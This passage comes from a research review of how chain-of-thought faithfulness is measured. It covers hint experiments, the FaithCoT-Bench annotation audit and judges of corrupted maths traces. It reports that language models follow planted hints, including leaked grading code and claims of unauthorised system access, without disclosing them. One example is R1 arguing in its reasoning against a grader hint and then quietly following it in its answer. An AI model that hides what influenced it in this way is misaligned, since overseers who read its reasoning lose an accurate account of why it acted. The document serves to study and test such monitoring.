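| Consistency | An earlier reply, scripted by the experimenter, in which the model has already answered X |
| Visual pattern | Ten worked examples with a black square beside the chosen option, then the question with a square beside X |
| Metadata | Data about the question, in tags, that list X as the answer |
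| Grader | Code for a checking function that accepts only X |
| Unethical information | A message that the model has gained unauthorised access to a system and that the answer is X |

When the models changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports that both acknowledged hints more often than their counterparts without reasoning training. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful traces were longer on average than faithful ones, so length alone could partly separate the two groups.

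### What a flip establishes

Over many questions, this design can show that a hint influences a model, because answers move to the hinted option more often than to the others. Each trace shows whether the model disclosed that influence. These findings provide little evidence about whether the rest of the trace is faithful.

Suppose the model switches to C and its trace gives a reasonable argument for C without mentioning the professor. The model may have settled on C because of the professor and then written an argument that had no effect on its choice. Or the hint may have changed how the model read the question, and the argument then led it to C. The trace is labelled unfaithful in both cases, even though the argument helped produce the answer in the second. A trace that mentions the professor can also misreport the computation, for example by overstating how much the professor's view influenced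 the answer.

Hints can also affect a model's reasoning without changing its answer. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) tested the model on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but a helpful one in less than 2%. It also rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had a helpful hint, so the hint was affecting its reasoning. A test that kept only cases where the hint changed the answer would miss this effect in the other cases.

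The Redwood replication found a similar asymmetry. All thirty models it tested were more likely to disclose an incorrect hint they had followed than a correct one. This is partly because the hint didn't cause some of the apparent switches to a correct hinted answer.

### Answers that would have changed anyway

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can answer A on one run and C on the next even without a hint. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that random changes are spread evenly over the options. For example, if the hint points to C and 4% of answers move to B and 4% to D, about 4% probably moved to C by chance.

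The assumption fails when the hint is correct. Researchers can only test a correct hint on questions the model first got wrong, and on a second try the model is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. In the Redwood replication, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 15% of these questions right when asked again without a hint, and Claude Opus 4.1 got about 31% right.

This problem is especially serious in the hint set that Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi built for *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (July 2026). They first gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B problems from two maths sets, AQuA-RAT and GSM8K, without a hint. When a model solved a problem, its trace counted as genuine. When it got one wrong, they asked it again and added a remark that the user thought the answer was a certain value, always the correct one, but wasn't sure.

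They kept the new trace if the model switched to the correct answer and a keyword filter found no phrase referring to the hint, such as "the user" or "suggested answer". The filter rejected only three traces. This produced 185 hint traces and 428 genuine ones for Llama, and 70 hint traces and 464 genuine ones for Qwen.

Because the hints were correct, every trace ends in a right answer, so a metric can't separate the two groups by detecting wrong answers. But if a model ignored the hint and simply did better on its second attempt, its trace would still be counted as hint-dependent. Llama solved 59% of its 185 hint problems when the researchers ran it once more without the hint. It failed both of two fresh attempts on only 47 of the 185, and Qwen did so on only 20 of its 70.

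This doesn't mean the hint had no effect in 59% of cases. Suppose Llama solves a problem in 60% of runs without the hint and in 90% of runs with it. If the hint never turns a right answer into a wrong one, 60 of every 90 correct answers with the hint would have been correct anyway, and the other 30 depended on the hint. The label is right for a third of these traces, but nobody can tell which third. Under the same assumption, the 59% figure implies that at most about 41% of Llama's flips depended on the hint.

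Angdembay and colleagues define the label to mean only that the answer changed within one pair of samples and the trace did not mention the hint. They treat the stronger claim, that the model started from the answer and wrote the trace to fit it, as an inference.

The two groups also differ in difficulty, since the genuine traces come from problems the model solved on the first attempt and the hint traces from problems it first got wrong. A simple classifier given only the model's internal representation of the question partly separated them, with an AUROC of 0.646 for Llama and 0.664 for Qwen. A faithfulness metric could therefore score above chance on this set just by responding to difficulty.

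Resampling can remove some of the bad labels. The Redwood replication asked each model the questions five times without a hint and dropped every question the model got right at least once, which removed about 41% of the correct-hint data. The median gap in disclosure between incorrect and correct hints fell from 34 to 19 percentage points, but a gap remained for all thirty models.

DeepSeek-R1's answers varied a lot through one commercial provider even with the temperature set to zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next word. Anthropic doesn't allow this setting when its models reason at length. Even repeatable answers could change just because the hint adds text to the prompt. A placebo hint that names no option would be a useful control for this.

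Incorrect hints give more reliable labels, because a model rarely switches to one particular wrong option by chance. The hint traces then end in wrong answers, so researchers would also need genuine traces with wrong answers. Otherwise, a metric could score well just by detecting mistakes.

### What counts as a mention

Even when the hint certainly caused the flip, someone has to decide whether the trace mentions the hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 flips from 12 open-weight reasoning models. Young used five of Chen and colleagues' six hints, and the hints always pointed to an incorrect answer.

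The first classifier searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and counted any match as a mention. The second, which Young calls the pipeline, used the same patterns and then had three language models vote on the traces without a match. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer and did not count passing mentions.

The faithfulness rates were 74.4% for the patterns, 82.6% for the pipeline and 69.7% for Sonnet. The pattern result is uncertain, because Young's separate figures for the five hints imply an overall rate of about 82%. The other two sets of figures are consistent, and they differ greatly by hint:

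| Hint | Flips | Pipeline | Sonnet 4 | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Unethical information | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how often two classifiers agree beyond what chance would produce:

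κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected if the classifiers' verdicts were unrelated. For sycophancy, the pipeline and Sonnet agreed on 56.5% of traces. Given how often each one says "faithful", unrelated verdicts would agree on about 53.7%, so κ is only 0.028/0.463, or 0.06.

For sycophancy hints, the pipeline labeled 883 traces faithful that Sonnet labeled unfaithful. Only 2 traces had the opposite labels. This may be because models often mention the user's opinion but then argue for the answer on other grounds. The pipeline counts the mention as enough, and Sonnet doesn't.

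The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked on faithfulness. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the pipeline, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth under the pipeline to third under Sonnet.

Young doesn't say that any one classifier is right, and the best choice depends on what the label is for. If the label is meant to show whether a reader could learn about the hint from the trace, a mention is enough. The stricter question given to Sonnet is harder to answer from the text alone, because a trace can mention a hint without indicating that it mattered. A judge that decides from the text whether the hint mattered is also judging much of what a faithfulness metric is supposed to measure, so its labels are a poor independent check on such a metric.

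DeepSeek-R1's reported faithfulness rate ranges from 39% (Chen and colleagues) to 94.8% (Young's pipeline), though the prompts and model versions also differed. In the Redwood replication, two judges scored the same R1 transcripts. The rate was much higher than Chen and colleagues' with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, and close to theirs with the older Claude 3 Opus.

One R1 transcript shows why judges disagree. The question was about a mentally competent 87-year-old who refused insulin, and the grader hint, a checking function, pointed to seeking a legal guardian. In its reasoning, R1 mentioned the function several times, wrote that it shouldn't rely on the function, and concluded that the patient should be allowed to refuse. In its visible response, R1 then argued for the guardian without mentioning the function. Opus 4.8 rated the trace faithful because the reasoning mentioned the hint and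 the answer followed it, while Claude 3 Opus rated it unfaithful because R1 had reasoned against using the hint.

The result also depends on which text the judge reads. In *Lie to Me*, Young searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answer texts.

A judge model can agree with people on most traces and still produce poor labels. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge, gpt-oss-20b, against their own labels for 100 traces. The judge agreed with them on 80, but only 36% of the hint mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These figures imply that 16 traces mentioned the hint, and that the judge found 5 of them and wrongly flagged 9 others. A judge that always answered "no mention" would have agreed with the researchers on 84 traces. The judge's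 overall rate of mentions was nearly right, at 14% against 16%, but validating a metric depends more on correct labels for individual traces, which the judge often got wrong.

### Influence without a mention

Zaman and Srivastava also question the rule itself. They argue that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any trace has to compress a computation spread across a whole network into a few sentences and will always leave something out. In most of their tests on three small models, the trace did not mention the hint in at least 80% of flips. They then looked for signs that these traces were faithful in other ways.

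One test applied two other metrics, the binary form of Filler Tokens and FUR, to the same traces. FUR trains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and counts the trace as faithful if forgetting any step changes the answer the model gives without a trace. For Llama 3.2 3B with the professor hint on StrategyQA, FUR counted 47 of 56 usable traces as faithful, while Filler Tokens counted 12 of 68. Both metrics need validation themselves, and they disagree too much to show that the hint-based labels are wrong.

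Another test asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. Zaman and Srivastava drew 128 samples per question and kept those in which the answer flipped. If n samples flipped and c of them mentioned the hint, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one mention is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16. The other two small models stayed below 0.5, and the figures for metadata and black-square hints hardly rose.

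The researchers see this as evidence that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But chance alone would produce a similar rise. If a model mentioned the hint in 13% of its traces, independently each time, at least one of 16 traces would mention it 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). A mention rate near zero would explain the flat results for the other hints. Zaman and Srivastava reply that different hints produce very different curves, but different mention rates could explain this too. The measure also doesn't give any single trace more room to mention the hint, and somebody monitoring a model usually reads only one trace.

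Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a hint into a part that acts directly on the answer and a part that goes through the trace. Write x for the question, xₕ for the question with the hint, c for the trace written without the hint and cₕ for the trace written with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then for each question

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

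indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c).

The direct effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when researchers add the hint but keep the old trace. The indirect effect is the change when they leave out the hint but replace the old trace with the one the model wrote after seeing the hint. For example, suppose the probability is 0.10 with the old trace and no hint, 0.40 with the old trace and the hint, and 0.55 with the new trace and no hint. The direct effect is then 0.30 and the indirect effect 0.45.

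With the professor hint, the average indirect effect was significantly different from zero for all three small models on all three tasks, even though the traces did not mention the hint. It was larger than the direct effect for Llama 3 8B on two tasks and smaller for Gemma on two tasks. The direct effect was usually larger with metadata hints, while the indirect effect was usually larger with black squares. Among the larger models, Qwen3-32B had a negative indirect effect with metadata hints, meaning its traces made the hinted answer less likely.

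These results are good evidence that a hint can affect the answer through a trace that doesn't mention it, so it would be wrong to dismiss every such trace as post-hoc rationalisation with no effect on the answer. However, part of the indirect effect may come from copying, because some of the traces state an answer. A trace that includes "the answer is C" will make the model more likely to choose C, whatever argument comes before it.

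The best reply is that a trace can affect an answer and still misrepresent the reasons for it. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the hinted trace reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that has to stay clear. A reader would think this interpretation led the model to its answer, when in fact the hint led the model to the interpretation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness (whether the explanation helped produce the answer) from explanatory faithfulness (whether it accurately describes the decision process). The mediation results are evidence only of causal faithfulness.

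Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful. They say hint tests measure whether a model reports a known influence, and the labels are safest to use as a measure of that. A metric meant to detect undisclosed influences should give a low score to a trace that doesn't mention the hint. But early answering and similar metrics test whether the answer depends on the trace, so a high score for the same trace may be correct.

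### Whether newer models still follow hints

Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests no longer work because the strongest models have stopped following the hints. When hints don't change a model's answers, there are no hidden influences to label. They call this the vanishing signal problem, and propose testing instead whether a model's explanation helps other models predict its answers to related questions.

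Anthropic's system cards appear to support them. The Claude 4 card, from May 2025, states that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less often than earlier models, and in some settings "essentially not at all". When it did use hints, it disclosed them about as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) goes further and states that Anthropic has no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness, because the earlier tests relied on subtle misbehaviour that the company no longer regularly saw in recent models.

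The Redwood replication contradicts this. It tested ten Claude models, ten GPT models, four Gemini models and six open-weight ones, and all thirty followed hints. Newer Claude models followed them less often than older ones, especially when the hint was incorrect, but far more often than the system cards suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never followed an incorrect hint from the user, but it followed incorrect visual patterns 24% of the time and followed leaked grading code even more often. The post credits Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, with pointing out the mistake in the system cards.

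The replication also has weaknesses. R1 followed incorrect hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and the post does not explain why. Its author was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions. Still, Anthropic's documents confirm only that the company stopped relying on these tests, and the claim that its models ignore hints looks wrong.

Correct hints yield few positive cases because strong models seldom get the original question wrong. Each model except Sonnet 4.5, which attempted the full set, left only 14 to 63 usable MMLU questions, and the post recommends much harder questions for future tests. Incorrect hints still flip many answers. GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow these hints and rarely mentioned them.

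The newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models in the replication show only a summary of their reasoning. The original trace may mention the hint even if the summary doesn't.

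## Human annotation as the reference

A planted hint provides a label only for the influence the researcher chose. Most traces people want to judge come from ordinary prompts, where nobody knows what caused the answer. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Shen, Wang and colleagues collected over 1,000 such traces, and two expert annotators judged whether each was faithful. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses these labels to test a detector that reads a model's internal states.

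### The traces and the annotation rules

The question set has 100 logic questions from LogiQA, 100 algebra problems from AQuA, and 100 factual questions from TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions. The other 78 are biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test for AI systems. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the reasoning traces.

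Both annotators were experts in language-model reasoning. They read the question, the trace and the final answer, then chose "faithful", "unfaithful" or "uncertain". They were instructed to judge faithfulness, not whether the answer was correct. A trace with errors still counted as faithful if it truthfully represented the model's reasoning. For each unfaithful trace, they recorded a reason and the steps responsible.

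The annotators classified about 42% of the unfaithful traces as post-hoc reasoning. Its signs were arguing mainly for the chosen option, barely analysing the rejected ones, revising earlier conclusions to fit the answer, and expressing confidence without support. They classified almost all the others as "spurious reasoning chains", whose steps look coherent but don't connect the question to the answer. The signs of these were skipped steps, unexplained reversals, weak or irrelevant justifications, and mostly incoherent reasoning. Skipped steps were the most common of the eight signs, at about 24%.

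The annotators first worked separately. They then discussed the traces on which they disagreed or had low confidence, and worked out the eight signs as they went. They also checked each other's labels and discarded any case they could not settle. After this, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across domains.

Those values are high, but they describe the annotators' final agreement. Suppose two annotators independently agree on 70 of 100 traces, settle another 25 by discussion and discard the last 5. Their final agreement is then 95 out of 95, even though they initially disagreed on 30 traces. Another pair might settle the same 25 differently.

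### What a reader can learn from the text

Shen and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning, and describe the visible signs as practical substitutes for it. Their approach works only if unfaithful reasoning produces signs in the text that an expert can recognise.

Readers can sometimes tell from a trace that it is unfaithful. In Phan and colleagues' experiment, one trace led to $20 but the model answered $18, a mismatch any careful reader could see. One trace in FaithCoT-Bench gives a subtler clue. The question asks for the surname of a New Yorker called Bernie who became famous in the mid-1980s for a controversial act. The model correctly chose Goetz, but supported this with a garbled account of a subway incident. When false statements lead to a right answer, the model may well have reached it some other way. An expert can notice this, but a metric that only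 deletes sentences can't. Human annotation also uses ordinary model output, which is an advantage over references that require edited models or altered text.

Even so, the Goetz trace isn't conclusive. The model may have associated the name with the subway and the 1980s, and used that association to choose its answer. The trace mentions both, so it could be a fairly accurate account of a badly remembered fact.

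The main objection to expert labels is that different computations can produce the same text. The small transformers that Wang, Alazali and Zhong trained could write the same arithmetic chain whether or not they used its middle step. Any annotator would have to give both chains the same label, which would be wrong for one of them. Two experts would make the same mistake, so their agreement would not reveal it.

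Some of the signs can also appear in a faithful trace. If a model jumps straight from the facts to a conclusion, a trace that makes the same jump is accurate. A one-sided explanation is also accurate if the model never seriously considered the other options.

In another published example, the question is what the word "coma" originally stood for. According to the trace, the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and has kept that meaning, and the trace ends with the conclusion that it never stood for a phrase. The annotators labelled the trace unfaithful on the grounds that it reversed its earlier reasoning without explanation. But the conclusion follows reasonably well from that reasoning, so the label is doubtful even as a judgment of the text alone.

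There is direct evidence that people struggle to see how the steps of a trace depend on one another. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people which steps in a reasoning text causally influenced later ones. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where they largely agreed, the majority's choice was right only 42% of the time. The correct answers came from counterfactual measurements, which may contain errors, and judging a link between two steps is a different task from judging a whole trace. But the result is a reason not to treat agreement among readers as evidence that they are right.

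Agreement among experts shows that people can apply the eight signs consistently. To test whether the signs indicate unfaithfulness, researchers could include traces where they know what caused the model's answer, such as those from hint experiments, and check how often the annotators label them correctly.

### How the eleven detectors ranked

Shen and colleagues compared eleven ways of detecting unfaithful traces. Five of them change the trace or the answer options and check whether the answer changes. Answer Tracing follows the probability of the answer as the trace unfolds, and Information Gain measures how much the question reduces uncertainty about the trace. Two use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to evaluate the trace. Step-Judge checks individual steps for errors, and Faithful-Judge assesses the whole trace. Perplexity and random guessing are the baselines.

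The main measure was F1, which combines the share of flagged traces that really are unfaithful (precision) with the share of unfaithful traces that get flagged (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

All eleven methods ran on the traces from Llama and Qwen. These are their average F1 scores over the two models and four domains, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Method | Average F1 |
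|---|---|
| Faithful-Judge | 72.2 |
| Step-Judge | 64.0 |
| Adding Mistakes | 52.1 |
| Answer Tracing | 46.7 |
| Early Answering | 45.4 |
| Random guessing | 39.8 |
| Paraphrasing | 39.1 |
| Option Shuffling | 38.0 |
| Information Gain | 37.7 |
| Removing Steps | 37.1 |
| Perplexity | 37.0 |

The judges have a clear lead, but the order of the methods below them means little. If a third of the traces were unfaithful, a detector that flagged every trace would score 50, higher than eight of these methods scored. The random classifier's kappa with the annotators was negative for both models in all four domains. That would be unusual for truly random guesses, so small differences between the other methods may be noise.

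Faithful-Judge has an advantage over the other methods. The judge prompt that Shen and colleagues published describes post-hoc rationalisation and spurious reasoning in much the same terms as the annotators' rules, and offers the same three labels. The judge also reads the same text as the annotators. Its score shows that a language model can apply the rubric roughly as the experts did, but if the rubric leads the experts to label a faithful trace unfaithful, the judge will score higher for giving the same wrong label.

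### How closely the labels follow wrong answers

Shen and colleagues emphasise that faithfulness and correctness are different, and found only a weak correlation between them (0.286). Angdembay and colleagues, who also built the set of correct-hint traces, audited the benchmark and came to a less reassuring conclusion. They used the version released in May 2026, which contains 1,303 traces with a full set of labels:

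| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

Of the 340 unfaithful traces, 233 have wrong answers, or 69%. A "detector" that flags every wrong answer would therefore do quite well. For a yes-or-no score like this one,

AUROC = (1 + share of unfaithful traces flagged − share of faithful traces flagged) / 2.

Based on the answers stored with the traces, and with unreadable answers counted as wrong, it flags 233 of the 340 unfaithful traces and 283 of the 963 faithful ones. That gives

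(1 + 0.685 − 0.294) / 2 = 0.696.

None of the purpose-built metrics in the audit did better than treating a wrong answer as a sign of unfaithfulness. Only an LLM judge did, with an AUROC of 0.782. Wrongness isn't a practical detector, because using it requires knowing the right answer. But its score shows that a metric could reach an AUROC of almost 0.70 on this benchmark just by spotting mistakes, without measuring faithfulness.

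The size of this problem depends on the version of the labels. In the paper's count, only 204 of 389 unfaithful traces (52%) had wrong answers. By the same formula, wrongness would then have an AUROC of about 0.64. Between the two versions, the number of correct but unfaithful traces fell from 185 to 107, although the total number of traces rose from 1,183 to 1,303. The maintainers must have relabelled or removed many of these traces, so the labels were evidently not settled despite the high kappa values. The older labels are no longer publicly available, so nobody can repeat the audit on them.

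### Documentation that reverses the categories

The benchmark gives each trace a code from 1 to 4 that combines faithfulness with correctness. According to its documentation, codes 1 and 2 are for correct answers and codes 3 and 4 for wrong ones, but Angdembay and colleagues found the reverse in the data. Among traces with a readable answer, 407 of the 409 with code 1 or 2 were wrong, and 785 of the 788 with code 3 or 4 were correct. The accuracy figures in the benchmark paper also match the data only if the documented meanings are swapped.

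Anyone who relied on the documentation would have concluded that 69% of the unfaithfulness occurs on correct answers, and would have swapped the results for the two groups. A metric's overall AUROC would not change, because odd codes mean faithful and even codes mean unfaithful in both the documentation and the data. A separate yes-or-no label supports this reading in 95.7% of cases. The yes-or-no labels can also be misread, because the annotators' instructions use 1 for faithful while the paper's formal definition uses 1 for unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues reported the reversed categories to the maintainers.

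### Whether annotators penalised wrong answers

The annotators may have been harsher on traces with wrong answers. The published examples show the correct answer next to the model's, and Angdembay and colleagues think it plausible that the annotators could see which answers were right. Even without an answer key, an expert can often tell. A reader who knows that an answer is wrong will probably look harder for gaps in the reasoning, which the rules tell annotators to look for. If so, part of the 69% is due to how the annotators read the traces rather than how the models wrote them.

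The models may also be less faithful on harder questions. Shen and colleagues found that 38% of traces for hard LogiQA questions were unfaithful, compared with 18% for easy ones. Biomedical questions also make up 29% of the wrong answers but only 1.5% of the correct ones, so comparing the two groups partly means comparing biology with logic and algebra.

Angdembay and colleagues reply that their results stay the same when they use the yes-or-no label, which does not mention correctness. But that label came from the same annotation process, so it would carry the same bias. They also point to their hint traces, whose labels don't depend on an annotator. These traces can help with some of the audit's other findings, but because they all end in correct answers, they can't show how much unfaithfulness occurs on wrong ones. They limit their claim about wrong answers to this benchmark. Researchers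 could test for the bias by giving some annotators a false answer key and checking whether their labels changed.

### Correct and wrong answers taken separately

A simple remedy is to compare correct answers only with correct answers, and wrong answers only with wrong ones. Detecting mistakes then doesn't raise a metric's score. Keeping only the correct answers, the filter that Pan and Pan studied, would discard most of the unfaithfulness that annotators marked.

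The audit gives these AUROCs for detecting unfaithful traces. The judge covers all four models and the other rows only Llama and Qwen:

| Signal | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step removal, reversed | 0.530 | 0.667 |
| Prefix instability, reversed | 0.481 | 0.659 |
| Unsupported steps | 0.541 | 0.626 |
| Number of steps | 0.547 | 0.622 |
| LLM judge | 0.679 | 0.830 |

A "reversed" score works only in the opposite direction from the one intended. Prefix instability measures how unsettled the answer is when the model has only part of the trace. The count of unsupported steps comes from a smaller model that checks whether one statement follows from others.

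Three metrics seem to work moderately well on correct answers, but one of them, the number of unsupported steps, mostly measures trace length. A longer trace has more steps that could lack support, and counting all the steps works about as well. When Angdembay and colleagues divided the number of unsupported steps by the total, the AUROC on correct answers fell to 0.528. Controlling for length hardly affected the other two metrics.

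None of the metrics is detectably better than chance on wrong answers. The samples are too small to rule out a modest effect, and the 95% interval for reversed step removal extends to 0.598. But most of the labeled unfaithfulness is in wrong answers, and these are also where a user most needs to know whether a trace faithfully shows how the model went wrong.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, remains above chance in both groups. Angdembay and colleagues never showed it the correct answers, but it could partly infer them, since its scores predicted whether an answer was wrong with an AUROC of 0.684. Separating the groups removes most of that advantage. Differences between the four models that wrote the traces also account for some of the judge's 0.679 AUROC on wrong answers. Within each model, its AUROC ranged from 0.599 to 0.657. In algebra, it reached 0.880 on wrong answers, perhaps because an annotator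 and a judge can both check algebra line by line. The judge's prompt, like Faithful-Judge's, lists post-hoc rationalisation and steps that don't support the answer as signs of unfaithfulness, so its lead has the same limitation as evidence.

### Why the step-removal score points the wrong way

Step removal is supposed to give faithful traces higher scores. For a question q, an answer a and a trace x with T steps, a simple score for the whole trace averages the drops in the answer's probability:

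S(x) = (1/T) Σᵢ [p(a | q, x) − p(a | q, x₋ᵢ)],

where x₋ᵢ is the trace without step i. On multiple-choice questions, p(a) is the probability of the chosen option's letter divided by the total probability of all the valid letters.

FaithCoT-Bench includes step-removal scores but not the code that computes them, so Angdembay and colleagues rebuilt the procedure from its description. On 30 traces, the rebuilt version's scores correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.71, so the two versions are similar but not identical. Angdembay and colleagues used the benchmark's scores for the audit.

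Those scores have an AUROC of 0.348 for identifying faithful traces. When a faithful trace is paired with an unfaithful one, the unfaithful trace therefore gets the higher score about 65% of the time. The AUROC is lowest among correct answers, at 0.333. Among wrong answers it is 0.470, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

Angdembay and colleagues attribute this to what the model can do without the deleted step. Suppose one model solves an algebra problem properly. The probability of its answer is 0.96 with the full trace and averages 0.93 with a step deleted, because the model can work out the missing step again. The score is the difference, 0.03. Another model can't solve the problem and writes an argument for an answer it already has. Only the argument supports that answer, so deleting a step lowers the average probability from 0.96 to 0.66, and the score is 0.30. The metric gives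 the rationalisation a faithfulness score ten times that of the real solution.

On this account, step removal measures how much the answer depends on the text, which is useful to know but isn't what the annotators were judging.

The disagreement doesn't prove that the annotators are right, though. A model that can answer without its trace may not have used the trace the first time either. In that case, an annotator would see coherent steps and label the trace faithful, but the low step-removal score would be more accurate. A model's ability to recover from a deletion doesn't show whether it originally used the step, so neither the annotators nor the metric can settle such cases.

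Reversing the score is not a safe solution either. It would help on the correct answers in this benchmark, but when a model can solve a problem only by writing out its work, a faithful trace should produce a large drop. The right direction depends on whether the model needs the trace, which varies by model and question.

The result also shows the risk of validating one metric against another. One signal that Angdembay and colleagues examined correlated at 0.87 with the step-removal score but predicted the human labels no better than chance. A researcher who used step removal as the reference would have thought the signal was an excellent detector.

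To get labels without annotators, Angdembay and colleagues used their hint traces and the genuine traces collected with them. On the multiple-choice problems, step removal had an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen, again in the wrong direction. Replacing the user's opinion with a note giving the answer key barely changed the results, which were 0.390 and 0.270.

This experiment rules out the annotators' habits as the only cause of the reversal. It is weaker evidence that step removal ranks faithful traces below unfaithful ones in general, because the way the researchers chose the traces favours their explanation. The genuine traces all come from problems the model had already solved, so it should recover easily when a step is missing, while the hint traces all come from problems it had failed at least once. Step removal would therefore separate the groups even if it measured only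 how well the model could solve each problem by itself. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the experiment as a replication of the mechanism, not as fully independent evidence.

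## Corrupted and instructed reasoning traces

FaithCoT-Bench has only 340 traces labelled unfaithful, and labelling them required two experts. Researchers who need more examples can make them by corrupting a sound trace or by giving a model the answer and telling it to write a justification.

### Damaging a sound trace

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, tested how well LLM judges detect damage to reasoning traces. They used 450 solutions from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions to competition maths problems in which people rated every step. They chose only solutions whose steps all had a positive rating, and the median length was 13 steps.

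For the first kind of damage, a language model rewrote one step so that it no longer followed from the earlier ones, and left the rest of the solution unchanged. In one rewrite, "add 19x" became "subtract 19x". For the second kind, the researchers deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution. They kept the beginning and end intact so that a judge couldn't succeed by checking only those.

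Three judges attempted three tasks. In the detection task, the judge saw a step and everything before it and decided whether the step followed. In the location task, it saw a whole solution and had to name the faulty step or report that there was none. In the grading task, it scored the completeness of a shortened solution from 0 to 4.

| Task and measure | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
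| Detection: altered steps flagged | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Detection: intact steps flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Location: faulty step named correctly | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Location: damaged solutions flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Location: intact solutions flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Grading: mean score after 70% deletion | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |
| Grading: rank correlation with reference scores after 70% deletion | 0.331 | 0.149 | 0.331 |

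DeepSeek caught more altered steps than the other two models, but it also flagged more intact ones. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives 82 points for o4-mini, 71 for GPT-4.1 and 65 for DeepSeek. In the location task, GPT-4.1 named the exact step slightly more often than DeepSeek, but DeepSeek was better at telling damaged solutions from intact ones (39 points against 34). o4-mini led on both measures.

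False alarms are a bigger problem for whole solutions than for single steps. If o4-mini checked each step of an intact 13-step solution separately, with a 10.4% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it would flag at least one step in 76% of such solutions (1 − 0.896¹³). When it read each solution as a whole, it flagged 40% of the intact ones.

All three judges graded too generously. After 70% deletion, the average reference score was 2.17, well below every judge's average. GPT-4.1 produced the reference scores using the original solution and the deleted steps. Mittal and Arike argue that this gave GPT-4.1 little advantage as a judge, because o4-mini's average was closer to the reference than GPT-4.1's at every level of deletion. The reference scores could still reflect GPT-4.1's mistakes about which steps were essential, and Mittal and Arike acknowledge that human scores would be better.

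### Incoherent text and hidden computation

*C²-Faith* defines a trace as causally faithful if each step follows logically from the steps before it. Mittal and Arike say this differs from FaithCoT-Bench's definition of faithfulness, which concerns the model's internal computation.

Nobody knows what computation produced the 450 original solutions. The raters checked only the mathematics, so some of the solutions could be error-free post-hoc rationalisations. A judge that looks for steps that don't follow would pass these, just as it would pass a correct chain from a skip-step transformer.

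The altered solutions are unfaithful in the trivial sense that another model wrote one of the steps afterwards. But a judge can notice this only because the step doesn't fit. If the original model had reasoned by the same invalid step, the trace would have been faithful, and a good judge would still have flagged the step. High scores on *C²-Faith* are therefore evidence that a judge notices incoherent text, but not that it knows how the model reached its answer.

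Judges can also miss incoherent text. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) examined a metric that counts a correct answer only if an LLM judge approves the reasoning. They took 720 correct maths solutions and slightly changed one number in the middle of each. DeepSeek's V4-Flash accepted 93% of the solutions both before and after the change, and Qwen3.6 accepted 98% both times. A smaller judge's acceptance rate rose from 90% to 92%.

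The two larger judges did react when the researchers changed the final answer, but they became more lenient again when the same wrong number replaced the right one throughout the trace. This suggests that they mostly checked whether the trace and the answer agreed. The judges in *C²-Faith* had an easier job, with shorter solutions and, in the detection task, a single step to check. Some of the changed numbers may also have been harmless, for instance if the right value appeared again later.

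### Telling a model to justify an answer

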